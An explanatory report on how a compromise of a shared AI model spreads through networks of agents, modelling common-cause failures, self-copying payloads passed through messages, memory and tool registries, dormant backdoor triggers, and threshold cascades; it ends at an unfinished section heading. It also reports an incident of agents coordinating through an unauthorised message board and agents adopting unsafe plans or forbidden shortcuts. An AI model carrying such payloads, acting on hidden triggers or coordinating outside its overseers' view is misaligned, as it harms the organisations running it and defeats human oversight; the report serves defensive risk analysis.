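# How a compromise of one shared AI model can spread through a network of agents, and how fast

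## What agents share, and the two routes by which trouble spreads

An AI agent is a program that uses a large AI model to carry out a task in several steps. It reads a request, picks an action, performs it with a tool such as an email account or a code editor, reads the result, and repeats until the task is done. Businesses began running agents in large numbers in 2025 and 2026. Most of the well-known ones depend on a handful of models, and many read material that other agents have written. A problem in one model or agent can therefore reach many others, possibly before anyone responsible has noticed it. Research on how this happens is new and borrows from epidemiology, computer security and the study of cascading failures in power grids and financial markets.

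The model inside an agent is a *foundation model*, a large AI model that a developer trains once and others use to build many applications. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are families of such models. On its own, a foundation model only turns input into output. The *harness*, the software around the model, gives it prompts, memory, tools, credentials and permissions, and turns its output into actions. Two agents that run on the same model can therefore differ a good deal in what they can do.

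Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents. Six hundred handle email, 300 write and review code, and 100 buy supplies. All of them call the same hosted model, meaning one that runs on its developer's servers and that customers reach over the network.

### Two layers of one network

In the *interaction graph*, the nodes are agents and the links are the channels through which one agent's output reaches another. Suppose each of the company's agents exchanges messages or files with about ten others, mostly in its own department. The graph looks decentralised because no agent has many more links than the rest, and a manager who saw only this graph could reasonably conclude that the system has no single point of failure.

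A second layer records what each agent depends on. It contains the same 1,000 agents plus the model they all run on, and it links each agent only to that model. The links form a star with the model at the center. The star is not visible in the first layer, where the model is not a node because no agent corresponds with it.

Components other than the model can also be hubs. If the company gave all its agents the same harness, that harness would be a second hub, and a failure across all 1,000 agents could come from either the model or the harness. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, group a common base model, a common training heritage and a common prompt under "model monoculture across agents". The three often occur together, which makes it hard to tell how much the model itself contributed to a shared failure.

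The second layer also extends beyond the company. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) draws a dependence graph for organisations rather than agents. Model developers themselves depend on cloud companies and chip makers, and a supplier's influence reaches all its "descendants", meaning every organisation that depends on it directly or through others. The company's agents are downstream of the model's developer, as are the agents of the developer's other customers.

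### Faults, compromises and the two routes

Trouble can start with a *fault*, which is accidental, such as an update that leaves a model worse at reading dates, or with a *compromise*, in which someone deliberately changes what a model or an agent does. Either can spread by two routes.

On the *common-cause route*, many agents go wrong because the model they all use has changed or has a flaw. The agents need no contact with one another, so the interaction graph does not affect which of them fail. With a hosted model, the developer makes a change once and agents pick it up the next time they call. A flaw may also be present from the start. A *dormant trigger* is an input that activates hidden behaviour in a model, memory or harness. Agents with the same hidden behaviour can therefore go wrong within the same hour, even months after the tampering.

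On the *contact route*, one affected agent passes the problem to others through messages, files, memory or tools. It passes on a *payload*, the content that changes an agent's behaviour. Spread by this route depends on the links between agents and on the *generation time*, the time between an agent being affected and affecting another. The people in charge have a *response time*, which runs from the start of a problem until someone or something has detected, traced and stopped it.

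| | Common-cause route | Contact route |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | An update makes the hosted model misread delivery dates, and all 100 purchasing agents order late | One purchasing agent writes a wrong supplier code into a shared file, and others copy it |
| Compromise | Someone tampers with the model before release and leaves a dormant trigger in it | An outsider's email carries a payload, and the email agent that reads it passes it on |

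A *co-failure* occurs when two or more agents fail on the same task or input. A co-failure alone does not show which route caused it, because a shared flaw and a copied error can produce the same failures.

Trouble can spread by the contact route without an attacker. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about the original article. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, because each rewrite used the previous one as its source. GPT-3.5 was already an old model then, and current models would presumably lose less.

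The routes combine when all agents share a weakness that a payload exploits. For example, a payload might work on four in five agents running model A and on none running model B. An affected agent that sends it to ten others will affect eight of them, on average, if all ten run A, and four if only half do. The average number of further agents that one affected agent affects is the *reproduction number*, and early spread sustains itself when this number is above one. A common model can therefore speed up the contact route even if the model itself hasn't changed.

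Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, gave three models from three developers a stock position to manage, and all three sold the whole of it after a single fake headline. They then simulated a market of agents that decide as these models do. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run, because each agent sold everything in one order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. This is an example of common cause, since the agents reacted in the same way to the same news feed. In another simulation, with no attacker, 400 agents that sell when prices fall deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. There the trouble spread through the price, because one agent's sale lowered the price that the next agent read, and that agent was also inclined to sell. The reaction to the fake headline can't be blamed entirely on sharing a single model, since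 models from different developers had the same weakness, and a mixture of the three might not have helped.

### Channels, and which of them need a human

Some links between agents pass content along automatically, while others need a person to act first. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agent products as of the end of 2025, which gives some idea of how common each arrangement is.

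Direct messages are the most obvious channel. Six of the 30 products, all enterprise platforms, support Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents. Agents can also use ordinary email. Six products, not necessarily the same ones, can start a task in response to an event, such as a new email or a database change, and run it with no human involvement. In the running example, one email agent's reply could trigger the next agent. A forum, where agents post and read in a common space, also needs no human if the harness checks it on a schedule. One post can reach every agent that reads the forum, but each sees it only at its next check.

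Shared files are probably the most common link at present. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely connect their agents on purpose. But agents that work for different employees still share documents, calendars and codebases, and these links don't appear on architecture diagrams. Whether a human checks what passes through them depends on local habit, such as whether someone reviews a coding agent's changes before another agent reads them. Three of the products in the index, all developer tools, ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing a file.

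Stored memory connects an agent to its own later sessions and to any other agents that read from the same store. It works without a human, and a payload stored there can remain after the conversation that introduced it ends. Tool registries, the catalogues a harness loads its tools from, also work unattended once someone has set them up. Twenty of the 30 products support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. A bad entry reaches every agent that loads it, so a registry that serves all 1,000 agents belongs in both the first and second layers.

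The graph may also be larger than its owner thinks. Reid and colleagues caution that a firm can believe it governs every agent in its system when a customer or supplier is using its own agent to communicate with the firm's. The company's purchasing agents would then have links it cannot inspect, quite possibly to agents running on the same model.

### Correlated failure and software monoculture

Hammond and colleagues treat the spread of errors and the similarity of agents as two separate hazards of networks. On similarity, they argue that only well-resourced organisations can train the most advanced models, so there are few of them. If that continues, many agents will run on a small number of similar models, which will have vastly more connections than other nodes in the network. These models would be critical nodes, whose failure matters far more than that of any one agent. The agents that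 depend on them would also inherit the same failure modes, security vulnerabilities and biases, so their failures would be correlated. Agents on nominally different models can share these flaws too, because training data overlaps and some models are trained on other models' output.

This is a structural argument to which Hammond and colleagues attach no probability, but it explains why testing agents one at a time can mislead. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents fails on 1% of tasks. If failures are independent, about ten agents fail on any given task, and rarely more than twenty. If the agents always fail together, the average is still ten, but all 1,000 fail on one task in a hundred and none fail on the rest. Testing a single agent would show a 1% failure rate in both cases. Experiments are needed to find where real agents fall between these two extremes.

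For decades, computer security experts have used the farming term *monoculture* for a population of computers that all run the same software and so have the same vulnerabilities. The Morris worm of 1988, an early program that copied itself across the internet, could infect only certain kinds of system. Clifford Stoll, who dealt with the worm at the time, wrote a year later that it had infected a couple of thousand of some fifty thousand machines, and that it would have disabled all of them if they had all run Berkeley Unix. A shared software library can create the same risk less visibly. The 2021 flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, affected an estimated hundreds of millions of devices, and many of their owners had never heard of Log4j.

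Monocultures persist because they have advantages. One product is cheaper to make and distribute than ten, and a large group of users finds bugs sooner, after which one repair serves everyone. With a hosted model, unlike desktop software, customers don't have to install the patch. Staufer and colleagues add that evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a theoretical analysis, argues that monoculture is "not the inevitable disaster its critics fear", because a common system can be improved for all its users at once, for example by combining several models into one.

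*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* considers organisations that decide with a common algorithm, so its reasoning applies mainly to the common-cause route. Sharing a model is less attractive when the agents are also in contact with each other. A developer can repair a hosted model for all 1,000 agents at once, but the repair does not clean the inboxes, files and memories that already contain a payload or a copied error. Hammond and colleagues suggest using a greater variety of models, monitoring for correlated behaviour, and releasing model updates gradually. These remedies also have drawbacks. Variety gives up some of the economies of a single product, and gradual release slows a good repair as much as a bad update.

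### How few models the agents run on

Nearly all of the 30 finished agent products that Staufer and colleagues indexed rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Only the developers of those three and some Chinese companies run models of their own. Nine products let the user choose among providers. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, selects the model automatically and supports only OpenAI's. The index gives each product equal weight, however many agents it runs.

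Enterprise spending on language models is also concentrated among a few providers. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), Anthropic received 40% of it in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those shares match figures from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, so they deserve some caution. Only 11% of enterprise teams changed provider within a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a provider they already used.

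Usage data give a more mixed picture. Much of the data comes from OpenRouter, a platform that passes customers' requests to more than 400 models and handles about 2% of the world's tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure usage. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, count a response as agentic if it ends with the model calling an outside tool. By that definition, agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later, and the number of tokens they used grew roughly 200-fold. Yet no provider dominates the platform. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, puts the largest provider's share of usage at 19% in July 2026. The platform's Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the providers' squared percentage shares, is about 1,150. A monopoly would score 10,000, and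 American merger guidelines set the threshold for high concentration at 1,800.

Measured concentration depends on the unit used. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) calculates the same index by developer from January 2024 to April 2026. Measured in tokens, the index fell by 26% to about 1,117, the level that nine developers of equal size would produce. Measured in dollars, it rose by 72% to about 3,436, the level that three would produce. Much of the gap comes from cheap open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. They account for nearly half the tokens but 15% of the spending. The right unit here would be agents, which neither measure counts. A platform that sells a choice of models also probably attracts customers who want that choice.

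The spread of trouble depends less on a model's share of the whole market than on whether agents in contact with one another run on the same model. The evidence on this is thinner but fairly consistent. In a survey by the venture capital firm a16z, an investor in OpenAI, 81% of enterprises had three or more model families in testing or production (*Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*). But on OpenRouter only 36% of applications used two or more models in April 2026, and the median application sent all its tokens to one. Both can be true if firms buy several models but use only one in each application. The company in the example would then have three stars in its second layer instead of one, for email, coding and purchasing, and most of an email agent's contacts would still run on the same model as it does.

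## Mathematical models of how fast a compromise spreads

On the common-cause route, the speed of spread depends on how the developer releases a changed model and how often each agent calls it. Suppose the company's 1,000 agents each call the hosted model once every five minutes, at staggered times, and the developer switches every customer to a compromised version at once. About 200 agents start using it each minute, so it reaches half of them in two and a half minutes and all of them in five. If the developer instead releases it to 1% of agents first, it reaches only ten until the next stage of the release.

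Real calls are less regular. If each agent calls at random moments, still once every five minutes on average, the new version reaches half the agents in about three and a half minutes and 95% in fifteen. An agent that calls the model only once a day, to order supplies, may not get the new version until the next morning. The number of affected agents rises fastest at the start and then slows, so there is no early period with only a few affected agents unless the developer releases the version in stages. If the compromise lies dormant until a trigger activates it, the compromised version has already reached every agent, and the pace depends on how fast the trigger reaches them. A trigger such as a date reaches them all at once.

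Adding more agents does not dilute a flaw that all of them share. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a version of this for a fleet of agents on one foundation model. They measure *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst few cases. Take again agents that each fail on 1% of tasks. If 1,000 of them fail independently, about 2% fail together on the worst hundredth of tasks, and in a fleet of 10,000 the share falls to about 1.3%. If they always fail together, it is 100% at either size. (Reliability engineers have long used a simpler tool for this, the beta-factor model, which divides failures into independent and shared ones.)

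Nagaraj and Lee add that an accident strikes at an arbitrary time, whereas an attacker chooses the moment. If an attacker gains more when more agents use a model, but the attack takes no more resources, the most widely used model is the most attractive target. They also conclude that monitoring cannot lower the shared risk at all. This claim is stronger than their others, and it depends on the assumption that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. That assumption does not hold for a company that delays large payments for an hour, which leaves time to review them. The numbers in their model are also illustrative.

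### Reproduction number, generation time and doubling time

On the contact route, R is the number of other agents that one affected agent contacts, multiplied by the chance that the payload works on each. If one agent is affected at the start, the first generation adds R agents on average, the second adds R², and the nth adds Rⁿ. When R is above one, the number of newly affected agents doubles every

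doubling time = generation time × ln 2 / ln R.

R determines whether spread sustains itself, but the speed also depends on the generation time. With a generation time of five minutes, the doubling time is 2.5 minutes if R is 4, five minutes if R is 2, and 19 minutes if R is 1.2. If agents read their messages only once a day, a compromise with an R of 4 takes five days to spread as far as it would in 25 minutes with a five-minute generation time.

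In an example with invented figures, each affected agent contacts four others within one five-minute cycle and then stops. The payload works on one of five equally common models. In a mixed network, where an agent's contacts are as varied as the population, R is 4 × 1/5, or 0.8. If all 1,000 agents run the vulnerable model, R is 4.

| Minutes | Total affected, mixed network (R = 0.8) | Total affected, one model (R = 4) | One model, allowing for repeated contacts |
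|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 21 | 21 |
| 15 | 3.0 | 85 | about 80 |
| 20 | 3.4 | 341 | about 280 |
| 25 | 3.7 | 1,365 | about 670 |
| 30 | 4.0 | – | about 930 |

In the mixed network, the spread dies out after affecting five agents on average. With one model, the running total passes 1,000 in the fifth generation, after about 25 minutes. That total is larger than the company's fleet because the simple formula counts every contact as a newly affected agent. The last column assumes that agents choose their contacts at random, so more and more messages go to agents that are already affected. The count then takes more than half an hour to level off at around 980. In the company's actual graph, each agent deals with the same ten or so other agents, so repeat contacts would begin sooner and the spread would take even longer.

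The correction makes little difference early on. A security team that stops everything after ten minutes finds about 21 affected agents, and one that takes fifteen minutes finds about 80. The number roughly quadruples with every further five minutes, until the payload starts to run out of new agents to infect.

The mixed network is safe in this example only because each agent's contacts run a mix of models. With four contacts per agent, R exceeds one when more than a quarter of them run the vulnerable model. If the company bought five models and gave each department a different one, 80% of an agent's contacts might share its model. R within the vulnerable department would then be 3.2, and the payload would spread through about a fifth of the company almost as fast as before.

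A shared model also makes outcomes more extreme without necessarily making them worse on average. Suppose an attacker doesn't know which model the agents run and picks at random from five payloads that each work on a different model. The average R is 0.8 in either network. All five payloads die out in the mixed network, while in the uniform network four fail completely and the fifth has an R of 4. Averaging R over many payloads would therefore hide the one that spreads, and an attacker who can find out which model the agents run will pick that one.

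R is also an average over agents. Suppose three in four affected agents pass the payload to nobody and the fourth passes it to sixteen. R is still 4, but about three in four introductions die out, and the rest spread faster at first than the table suggests. Measured spread also looks uneven. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of payloads that move between agents' memories, 43% of the agents infected early enough to have time to spread the payload infected no one, and the top fifth accounted for 62% of onward infections. The median generation time was ten time steps for every model tested and mainly reflected how often the schedule gave agents a turn. If that holds elsewhere, the model mostly affects R, through the chance that a payload works, while the harness sets the generation time.

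### The five factors behind R

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, breaks R into five factors that a defender could in principle measure one at a time:

R = contact rate × active lifetime × delivery × success × persistence.

The contact rate is the number of contacts an affected agent makes per unit of time, and the active lifetime is how long it keeps making them. The other three factors are probabilities: that the payload arrives (delivery), that it works on the agent that reads it, and that it then stays in place (persistence). Each factor has its own controls. Restricting messages lowers the contact rate, quarantining suspicious files lowers delivery, and preventing agents from editing start-up files lowers persistence. Detecting an affected agent and revoking its credentials shortens its active lifetime.

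In the example above, the contact rate is 0.8 a minute, the lifetime is five minutes, and delivery and persistence are certain. The shared model affects R through success, which is 1 in the uniform network and 0.2 in the mixed one. Response time affects both R and the number of agents affected when help arrives. If affected agents stay active for ten minutes instead of five, R in the mixed network rises from 0.8 to 1.6, and the variety of models is no longer enough to stop the payload.

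Using a single R means assuming that all agents are alike, so Matsuoka also considers two classes of agents. Networked agents can write messages and shared files, while more isolated agents mostly work with their own tools but use some of what networked agents produce. Each entry below is the average number of agents in the column's class that one affected agent in the row's class affects before responders remove it. Matsuoka chose the values for illustration.

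| Affected agent | Networked, baseline | Isolated, baseline | Networked, with controls | Isolated, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Within each class the baseline looks safe, since 0.75 and 0.45 are both below one. But a networked agent can affect an isolated one, whose output then affects another networked agent. One affected networked agent leads to 1.15 new cases in the first generation, 1.26 in the second and 1.38 in the third. The number that takes the place of R is the matrix's *spectral radius*, the factor by which each generation eventually multiplies the last. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) it is

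½ × [a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)],

which gives 1.092 for the baseline and 0.381 with controls. The controls are message isolation, quarantined imports, start-up files that agents can't change, and faster removal.

If a and d are both below one, a real design can be checked with one inequality. The loop between the classes sustains spread exactly when bc is greater than (1 − a)(1 − d). In the baseline, bc is 0.22 and (1 − a)(1 − d) is 0.1375, so the compromise spreads. Halving either cross-class term, b or c, would reduce bc to 0.11 and stop the spread without any change inside either class. A team that tested the two departments separately would have no reason to examine the cross-class terms.

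A spectral radius of 1.092 also means very slow growth, with new cases doubling about every eight generations. That is 40 minutes if a generation takes five minutes and more than a week if it takes a day. A compromise that crosses the threshold can sustain itself but may still spread slowly enough to be stopped.

Matsuoka states that the calculation covers early spread, when nearly every agent is still unaffected, and treats agents of one class as acting independently. The second assumption is less realistic when agents share a model, because a payload that works on one agent probably works on its neighbours too. The matrix also leaves out compromised releases and broadcast triggers, so a single such event can compromise every agent in a fleet even when the spectral radius is far below one.

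### AgentWorm's projection for 40,000 agents

Several models take at least some of their numbers from experiments. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a self-copying payload on an isolated network of agents running OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. The payload completed its full cycle in 40% to 84% of trials, depending on the AI model. The researchers then projected its spread through 40,000 agents, roughly the number of active OpenClaw instances at the time.

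The projection is a *susceptible-infected-susceptible* model, a standard form in epidemiology for diseases that leave no immunity. An infected agent meets five peers in each interaction cycle. At the end of the cycle there is a 5% chance that someone cleans it, after which it can catch the payload again. Five peers at 40% to 84% success gives 2.0 to 4.2 new infections per infected agent per cycle. The paper's larger figure, an R of 21 to 32, compares the rate of growth with the rate of clean-up:

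R = ln(1 + peers × success rate) / −ln(1 − clean-up rate).

For the most resistant model, this is 1.10 divided by 0.051, or about 21. Infection then settles at 95% to 97% of all agents, and with the least resistant model it nears that level in seven or eight cycles. If operators clean half of all infected agents in every cycle, 37% to 58% of all agents remain infected. By the same formula, operators would have to clean two thirds to four fifths of infected agents in each cycle to end the outbreak.

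The contact assumption has the largest effect on these numbers. At 5% clean-up, an agent stays infected for an average of twenty cycles and meets 100 peers, which the projection treats as new contacts drawn from the whole population. Most agents probably deal with the same few others repeatedly. An agent with five fixed peers, one of which infected it, can infect at most four more. Early spread could still sustain itself, since the agent would infect an average of 1.6 peers (40% of four) in the first cycle alone. But an R of 21 to 32 would be impossible, and the payload could reach distant parts of the network only by passing through the agents in between.

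The success rates could be too high or too low. Zhang and colleagues expect real spread to be slower, because busy channels bury a payload among other messages, human readers may notice it, and some operators tighten the default settings. But they counted a trial as a success only if the payload also carried out its harmful action, and some agents blocked the action but still passed the payload on. With the most resistant model, the payload was passed on in 55% of trials, while 40% of trials also completed the harmful action.

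The projection assumes a constant clean-up rate, which is a guess. In practice, there would more likely be no clean-up until somebody noticed the compromise, and then a lot at once. The projection also doesn't specify how long an interaction cycle lasts, so "seven or eight cycles" could be an afternoon or a week. In one timestamped trace from the paper, an agent received the payload at 14:32:50 and sent it to a newcomer in the same channel at 14:34:45. At that pace, eight cycles would take about a quarter of an hour. But the newcomer happened to arrive 25 seconds after the first agent had finished installing the payload, and a quiet channel might have had no newcomer all day.

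### Spread that starts by accident

The same mathematics applies when there is no attacker. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) respond to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. They divide such an event into three processes: an agent occasionally comes up with an unsafe plan by itself, other agents adopt the plan when they read about it, and affected agents recover, either by correcting themselves or because someone isolates or resets them.

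The first process depends on the number of decisions agents make. If an agent has a chance p of producing a bad plan at each decision, the chance of at least one bad plan in M independent decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^M. The company's 1,000 agents, each making one decision every five minutes, make 288,000 decisions a day. If p is one in 100,000, the chance of at least one bad plan per day is 94%. If testing cut p to a tenth of that, the daily chance would fall to about 25%, but the agents would still produce roughly two bad plans a week.

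How far a compromise spreads depends on R, which Wu and colleagues write as fan-out times adoption: the number of agents that receive the plan while its source is still affected, multiplied by the chance that each acts on it. When R is below one, a single case grows to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases, or five when R is 0.8 and twenty when R is 0.95. A fleet just under the threshold can therefore still have sizeable outbreaks. For several kinds of agent, they use the same type of matrix as Matsuoka.

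Wu and colleagues measured something close to adoption. Agents in four model set-ups did harm in 0% to 5% of ordinary tasks, but in 40% to 95% of tasks that they took over with an unsafe plan already under way. If those figures were adoption rates, R would exceed one at a fan-out of only 1.1 to 2.5 agents. Wu and colleagues caution against reading them that way, because an agent that carries out a plan may not pass it on. They also did not measure contact or recovery rates, so the value of R in a working system remains unknown.

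| Model | What spreads | What ends it | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matsuoka | A lasting compromise | Removal by responders | Chosen for illustration |
| Zhang and colleagues | A self-copying payload | Clean-up at a constant rate | Measured success, assumed contacts and clean-up |
| Wu and colleagues | An unsafe plan | Self-correction, isolation or reset | Measured harm after exposure, no contact or recovery rates |

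Other work applies the approach to mistakes and opinions. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) calculates a reproduction number, which can change from round to round, for false claims that agents pick up from each other. Jenkins's *Critical Mass* derives one for corrupted behaviour that spreads through relationships of trust. The thresholds in these models are not always comparable. *Contagion Networks* (2026), which models how one agent's preferences influence another's judgments, sets each agent's influence on itself to one. Its spectral radius is therefore never below one, and the relevant measure is how far it exceeds one, so a value of 1.05 would not mean the same thing as it would in Matsuoka's model.

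A shared model can combine the two routes at the first step. Wu and colleagues point out that shared prompts and model versions can make the initial failures cluster. If the same flaw produces twenty bad plans at once instead of one, an outbreak with an R of 4 runs about eleven minutes ahead of the timetable above. With an R of 0.8, the outbreak still dies out, but after a hundred cases instead of five.

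### Thresholds and sudden jumps

In the models described so far, each contact has its own chance of spreading the compromise, and one contact may be enough. In a *threshold model*, an agent acts only once enough others have. The sociologist Mark Granovetter introduced the best-known version in the 1970s to explain riots. Threshold models suit agents that sell because others are selling, or that use a forbidden shortcut after seeing many others use it.

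In a threshold model, each agent acts once a set number of others have acted. If ten agents have thresholds of zero, one, two and so on up to nine, the first acts unprompted, the second acts because the first has, and within ten rounds all ten have acted. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) describes another group of ten, in which five agents have a threshold of zero and five have a threshold of nine. The first five act at once, but the rest never do because each needs nine others to act first. The average threshold is 4.5 in both groups. *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (2026) states more formally that a cascade has to get through every intermediate stage, so counting the agents with low thresholds isn't enough. Small changes in the distribution of thresholds can determine whether all the agents act or none do.

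Now suppose the company's 1,000 agents run one model with one prompt, and each joins in once 300 others have. If 299 agents start, no others join, but if 300 start, the other 700 all join at their next decision, within five minutes. Someone monitoring the number of participating agents would have no warning of the jump. If the agents had a range of thresholds, they would join over many rounds, which would leave some time to notice the trend.

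Variety among agents has a drawback in this setting that it lacks in the simple R model. A compromise needs no outside push to start among the ten agents with evenly spaced thresholds, but it would never start on its own among ten agents that all have a threshold of five. Identical agents resist a small disturbance better than varied agents do, though they resist a large one worse.

Both effects appear in Wang and Saxena's simulated stock market. When they replaced a single prompt with five investor personalities, 200 agents running one of the models crashed the market after a fake headline in only 4% of runs, because agents with the more patient personalities held their shares. With 400 agents, the market still crashed every time. With another model, a programme of sell orders never caused a crash when 400 agents shared the single prompt, but it caused one in every run with the five personalities,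 because some agents were now momentum traders, which sell when prices fall. In a separate test, agents automatically sold once they had lost 3%. The price fell by more than half in 400 of the 450 shocks, because each round of selling pushed more agents past that limit.

Deference to peers can by itself make agents fail together. Nagaraj and Lee model agents that are more likely to act when the rest of the fleet does, and find that this multiplies the average harm. If agents also defer more under stress, their failures become correlated even without a shared shock.

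Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured how sharp the thresholds are for Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. They showed the model a political post, told it how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post, and asked whether it would share it too. They asked each version of the question 200 times. The answers were partly random, so agents running the same model did not have a single threshold. Usually the chance of sharing rose gradually with the number of followed accounts that had shared the post.

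In their simulations, an agent gets another chance to share a post each time one more of its contacts shares it. With a 10% chance at each exposure, an agent has a 65% chance of sharing after ten exposures. Each agent therefore behaves as if it had drawn a random threshold at the start, so the mathematics is again that of Granovetter's model. Sudden jumps in cascade size still occurred even though sharing was a matter of chance. On a random network with an average of five contacts per agent, cascades stayed small until the starting group reached a critical size, which was between 6% and 21% of agents depending on the post. Above that size, cascades reached most of the network.

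Baumann and Starnini then used the measured answers to predict cascades among 1,000 agents. For most posts, the predictions closely matched full simulations in which the model made every decision. The researchers say this match is to be expected, since the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two counts. A company could therefore test a single agent and estimate the tipping point for a thousand, provided the test includes everything the agents respond to, which is hard to achieve for agents with memories, tools and different tasks.

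### Chains, forums and hubs

The shape of the interaction graph affects how fast and how far a compromise spreads. In a chain, each agent passes its output to only one other, so R can't exceed one. The chance that a payload gets through shrinks with each hand-over. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each one, it reaches the tenth agent 39% of the time. Even if every hand-over succeeded, a payload would take nearly three and a half days to pass through a chain of 1,000 agents at five minutes each.

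When every agent reads the same forum, by contrast, one post can reach all the others, so R is the number of readers multiplied by the chance that the post works on each. If that chance is 10%, R exceeds one once there are more than ten readers. If the 1,000 agents check the forum every five minutes at staggered times, half have read the post after two and a half minutes. A compromise can therefore spread between agents on a busy forum as fast as it would through a new release of the shared model, and the attacker needs only a forum account.

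Hubs, agents with far more links than the rest, lie between these extremes. They matter more than their number suggests, because a payload that follows a random link is likely to arrive at an agent with many links. In a randomly connected network, R is the chance of success per link multiplied by

(average of squared links / average links) − 1.

If 1,000 agents have ten links each and a payload succeeds on 8% of links, R is 0.72. If ten of those agents have 100 links each instead, the average number of links rises only from 10 to 10.9, but R rises to 1.38. The change would be barely visible in an inventory that recorded only the average number of links.

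Agents with many links may also share a post after a smaller fraction of their contacts have. In tests by Baumann and Starnini, an agent almost never shared a post when two of its 10 contacts had, but shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of its 100 contacts had. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once around 30% of them had, compared with around 10% for an agent with 152. In a network with strong hubs, predictions that ignored this effect were off by 17 to 38 percentage points of the population on average. They usually put the tipping point too low, but for one post on a sparse network they failed to predict a large cascade.

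*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest simulations, with up to 100,000 agents. Pairs of agents try to settle on the same word, and each agent remembers its last five encounters. The agents follow response tables extracted from four models, which takes much less computation than calling a model every time. For three of the four models, agents agreed fastest when every agent could meet every other and slowest when each had only four fixed partners. The largest slowdown was about twelvefold, but for the same model it was less than twofold with 16 partners per agent, so cutting links slows spread substantially only if very few remain.

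Passaro and colleagues also measured how many stubborn agents, which always use the rival word, are needed to overturn a word that everyone has already adopted. In a network of 10,000 agents with strong hubs, the median share needed was 3% when the stubborn agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they sat at random positions and 35% when they had the fewest links. An attacker could therefore succeed with 300 agents at the hubs instead of 1,600 at random positions. The stubborn agents need no payload and send nothing that a filter would flag as an attack.

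Sparse networks were slower to reach agreement, but with randomly placed stubborn agents they were often easier to overturn than fully connected ones, so designers may face a trade-off. Llama 3.1, the fourth model, differed on both measures. Its networks with four partners per agent were sometimes the fastest to agree and, when the stubborn agents opposed the favoured word, the hardest to overturn. Changing the model can therefore reverse the effect of the network's structure. Every population in the study used a single model, so it remains open whether a mixture of models would be harder to tip.

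## Experiments on whether agents built on one model fail together

A mixture of models makes a fleet safer only if the models tend to fail on different tasks. Suppose the company has three agents check each supplier's invoice and follows the majority. Each agent gets 5% of invoices wrong, and the vote is wrong when at least two agents get the same invoice wrong. If the agents fail independently, this happens on 0.7% of invoices (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³), about a seventh of a single agent's error rate. Three agents that run the same model are unlikely to fail independently, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

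### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers face the same problem when they calculate how much a backup pump or a second sensor helps. In their *beta-factor model*, a share β of each component's failures has a common cause and takes out every component at once, while the rest strike each component independently. If each component fails with probability p, a two-out-of-three vote fails with a probability of about

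βp + 3 × [(1 − β)p]².

If β is 90%, each of the three agents' 5% failure rate splits into a shared part of 4.5% and an independent part of 0.5%. Two independent failures coincide on fewer than one invoice in 10,000, so the vote is wrong about 4.5% of the time, compared with 5% for a single agent. The 90% is an illustrative figure, not a measurement.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Three-agent vote goes wrong | Five-agent vote goes wrong |
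|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

Adding two more agents cuts the error rate to about a sixth when failures are independent, but makes almost no difference when half or more of the failures are shared. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, prove the same point for agents that audit other agents. In one example, they assume that the shared part of failures is 90% for an auditor from the same model family, and that an internal audit team has a 60% chance of reporting a fault. A conventional internal audit then uncovers 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. Because both inputs are assumptions, the example illustrates the effect of heavy sharing but is not evidence that sharing is that heavy.

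The beta-factor model also attributes every shared failure to a shared component, which is too simple. In the 1980s, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that different people had written independently from one specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The usual explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Two agents on one model could therefore fail together because the task is hard, so measuring the model's contribution requires a comparison with agents on different models.

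### Two agents and 18,000 missions

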